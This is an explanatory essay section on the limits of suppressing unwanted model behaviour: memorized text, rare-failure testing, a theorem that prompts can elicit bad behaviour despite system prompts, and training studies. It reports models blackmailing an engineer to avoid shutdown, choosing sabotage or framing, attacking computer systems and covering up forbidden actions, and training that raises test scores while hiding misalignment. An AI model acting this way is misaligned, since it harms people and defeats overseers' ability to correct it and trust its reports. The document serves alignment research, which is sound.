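For most behaviour, removing the capability isn't a sensible goal. A model that can write a business email can also write a blackmail letter, and it needs to know about fraud to warn anyone about it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictional company is about to shut down an AI system. Before extra training, the model decided to blackmail an engineer over an affair. Afterwards, it listed blackmail as its first option, explained why that would be wrong, and accepted the shutdown. The training changed what the model chose to do, though it could clearly still have written the threat.

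Memorized novels are unusual in that a model can do without the exact wording of a book like *Harry Potter*. Removal is a sensible goal for particular texts, private records and perhaps some dangerous knowledge, but not for dishonesty or manipulation.

If a developer releases a model's weights, other people can train the model further, so any suppression has to survive that training. The experiments on recovered text suggest that suppression by current methods would not survive it.

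### Averages and rare failures

The strongest of the four arguments concerns testing:

1. An instruction can greatly reduce average copying and still leave occasional long copies.
2. A test on typical prompts can rule out only failures that are fairly common.
3. A promise that something will never happen covers every prompt, including rare and hostile ones.
4. Good average results therefore can't support such a promise.

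If a test of *n* independent prompts finds no failures, it rules out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand clean answers are thus compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. Even this bound holds only if users write the same kinds of prompts as the testers did.

A test can also lose its value if developers train a model on similar material. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that resembled its blackmail test, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. They consider such training risky because it improves the score without much improving the model's general behaviour, which makes misalignment harder to detect. They also caution that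 Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail test and similar tests does not guarantee safety.

Testers can measure some rare failures without waiting for them to occur. When they know the exact text a model might have memorized, they can calculate the probability that the model will reproduce it, even if that probability is tiny. They can't do this for deception because nobody can list every sentence that would deceive a user. Testers instead have to look for prompts likely to provoke deception, and they can't know what they have missed.

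A developer can also combine several imperfect controls. If an instruction fails once in 1,000 times and a filter misses one in 100 of those failures, together they would let through one in 100,000, provided that their failures are independent. They may not be independent, because a model instructed to be original might change a few words of a memorized passage, and an exact-match filter would miss the altered copy.

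### A theorem about worst cases

A theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) makes the gap between averages and worst cases more precise. In the paper's summary, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has a nonzero probability of showing, though the theorem itself relies on further assumptions.

The team gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a behaviour such as politeness. It treats the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

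*P* = α × *P*₋ + (1 − α) × *P*₊

Here *P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the average score of *P*₋ is no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two components stay distinguishable. However much text comes from *P*₋, their predictions for the next sentence differ on average by more than β, a fixed positive number. The measure of difference is KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

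For any small number ε, there is then a prompt after which the model's average score falls below γ + ε. The number of sentences needed is at most

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

The proof resembles updating a belief on evidence. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the model's next sentence comes from the ill-behaved component are

(α / (1 − α)) × (*P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*))

Each additional sentence typical of *P*₋ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than β on average, so a small α delays the change but does not prevent it.

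Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for two behaviours in Llama models. If log(1/α) is 20, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight, α, of about one in 500 million. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences to the limit.

Another of their theorems, under stronger assumptions, covers standing instructions such as a system prompt. These increase the number of sentences a prompt needs roughly in proportion to their length, but some prompt still overcomes them. In an experiment on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, the model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

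A method can be nearly as good as possible on average and still give little protection in the worst case. The clearest example is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program generates *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best possible trade-off between a model's reward and how far it departs from the original model. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-*n* came close to that limit. Yet in Wolf and colleagues' framework, choosing the best of 1,000 answers raises the number of sentences by only log(1,000)/β, or 1.4 when β is 5.

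### What the theorem leaves out

Assuming only nonzero probability would be very weak, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so a model gives every sentence at least a tiny probability. The theorem requires a whole component that behaves badly after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned models as stand-ins. Their results fit the theory but don't establish that ordinary models contain such components.

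The theorem also assumes that the prompt is the only way to influence a finished model, so it doesn't cover output filters or methods that alter a model's internal state as it runs. The team argues that its results make such controls more important. The theorem also treats sentences individually and assumes that each has one correct score, but real judgments can depend on a whole answer, and people disagree about them.

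Proving that such a prompt exists doesn't show how often ordinary users would come across it or how hard it would be to find. The prompt must also fit within the model's input length limit, but a few sentences easily would.

The claim that some prompt will get a model to copy a passage is trivial, because the prompt can contain the passage and ask the model to repeat it. How prompts bring out memorized text is more informative. Longer excerpts from *Beloved* may have brought out more of the novel because each added sentence made it more likely that the task was to continue the book. But a longer prompt can't bring out a passage the model hasn't memorized, which may be why some sections of *We Were Eight Years in Power* never appeared.

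Wolf and colleagues also suggest that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. Their estimate of β was five times higher for the chat model than for its base model. In the formula, log(1/α) would have to rise about fivefold to compensate. They present this as a conjecture, and the evidence comes from two behaviours in one family of models.

### Does other behaviour resist as strongly?

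Instructions that fail to suppress memorized text won't necessarily fail to suppress other unwanted behaviour, so the argument that they will is the weakest of the four. Training produces both, but in a memorized passage it puts almost all the probability at each step on one token, while for most behaviour the probability is spread over many possible responses.

Suppose an instruction lowers the logit of the unwanted option by 3 relative to the alternatives. A memorized token with a probability of 99.97 percent drops only to about 99.3 percent, while a 60 percent chance of flattering the user drops to 7 percent. Treating flattery as a single choice is a simplification, but it shows why an instruction can fail against a memorized line and still work well against a habit like flattery.

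When unwanted output is concentrated in one exact wording, it is harder to suppress with instructions but easier to block with a filter. A filter can match the words of a known passage, but flattery can be worded in countless ways. Copied plots and characters can also be worded in many ways, and the MemFree filter did not reduce them.

Models also strongly favour a few outputs in some tasks other than reciting books. For example, they give stock solutions to altered riddles and tell the same joke about atoms again and again. These habits can be overcome, since newer reasoning models do better on Memo Trap when they reason for longer. The best predictor of whether a behaviour will resist instructions is probably how strongly the model favours it when nobody has forbidden it. Rana found this for single words, but researchers would have to test it separately for lying or flattery.

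Patterns in training text can also influence a model's behaviour without the model reciting the text. Kutasov and colleagues think this explains why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Those models' safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and included few tasks in which the model used software tools. Faced with an unfamiliar task, a model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and done what AI characters often do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, pretraining can shape what a model does as well as what it writes, though this behaviour was much easier to change than firmly memorized text.

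### How far alignment training generalizes

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often the resulting models chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| About as much, with ethical reasoning added | About 3% |
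| About 85 million tokens, with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

Thousands of examples of the right action had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Explaining the reasons for the action helped much more. In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. This data resembled the test least, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour.

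The quality of the answers mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Leaving out that step removed most of the benefit.

Other training material worked without showing the model any conversations. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI characters, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories did not target blackmail. The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

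This is good evidence that some training changes behaviour well beyond its own examples. But the researchers tried many datasets against the same few tests, which favours methods that suit those tests. The broader audit only partly addresses this problem. Most of the experiments also used older or smaller Claude models. The researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on training tasks that reward it.

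Training methods developed by AI systems have also worked on new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents devised training for ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic notes that such tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. That check matters because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found that training on unrelated books could undo a chatbot's suppression of memorized text.

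Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the work of an Anthropic team that studies models' internal processes. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

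These accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues looked for the training that generalized best and found that the obvious approach did not generalize well, while Lindsey describes how such training often turns out. Kutasov and colleagues' results also include a sign of narrow learning. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

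Checking whether training has worked may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of what led to an action. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.
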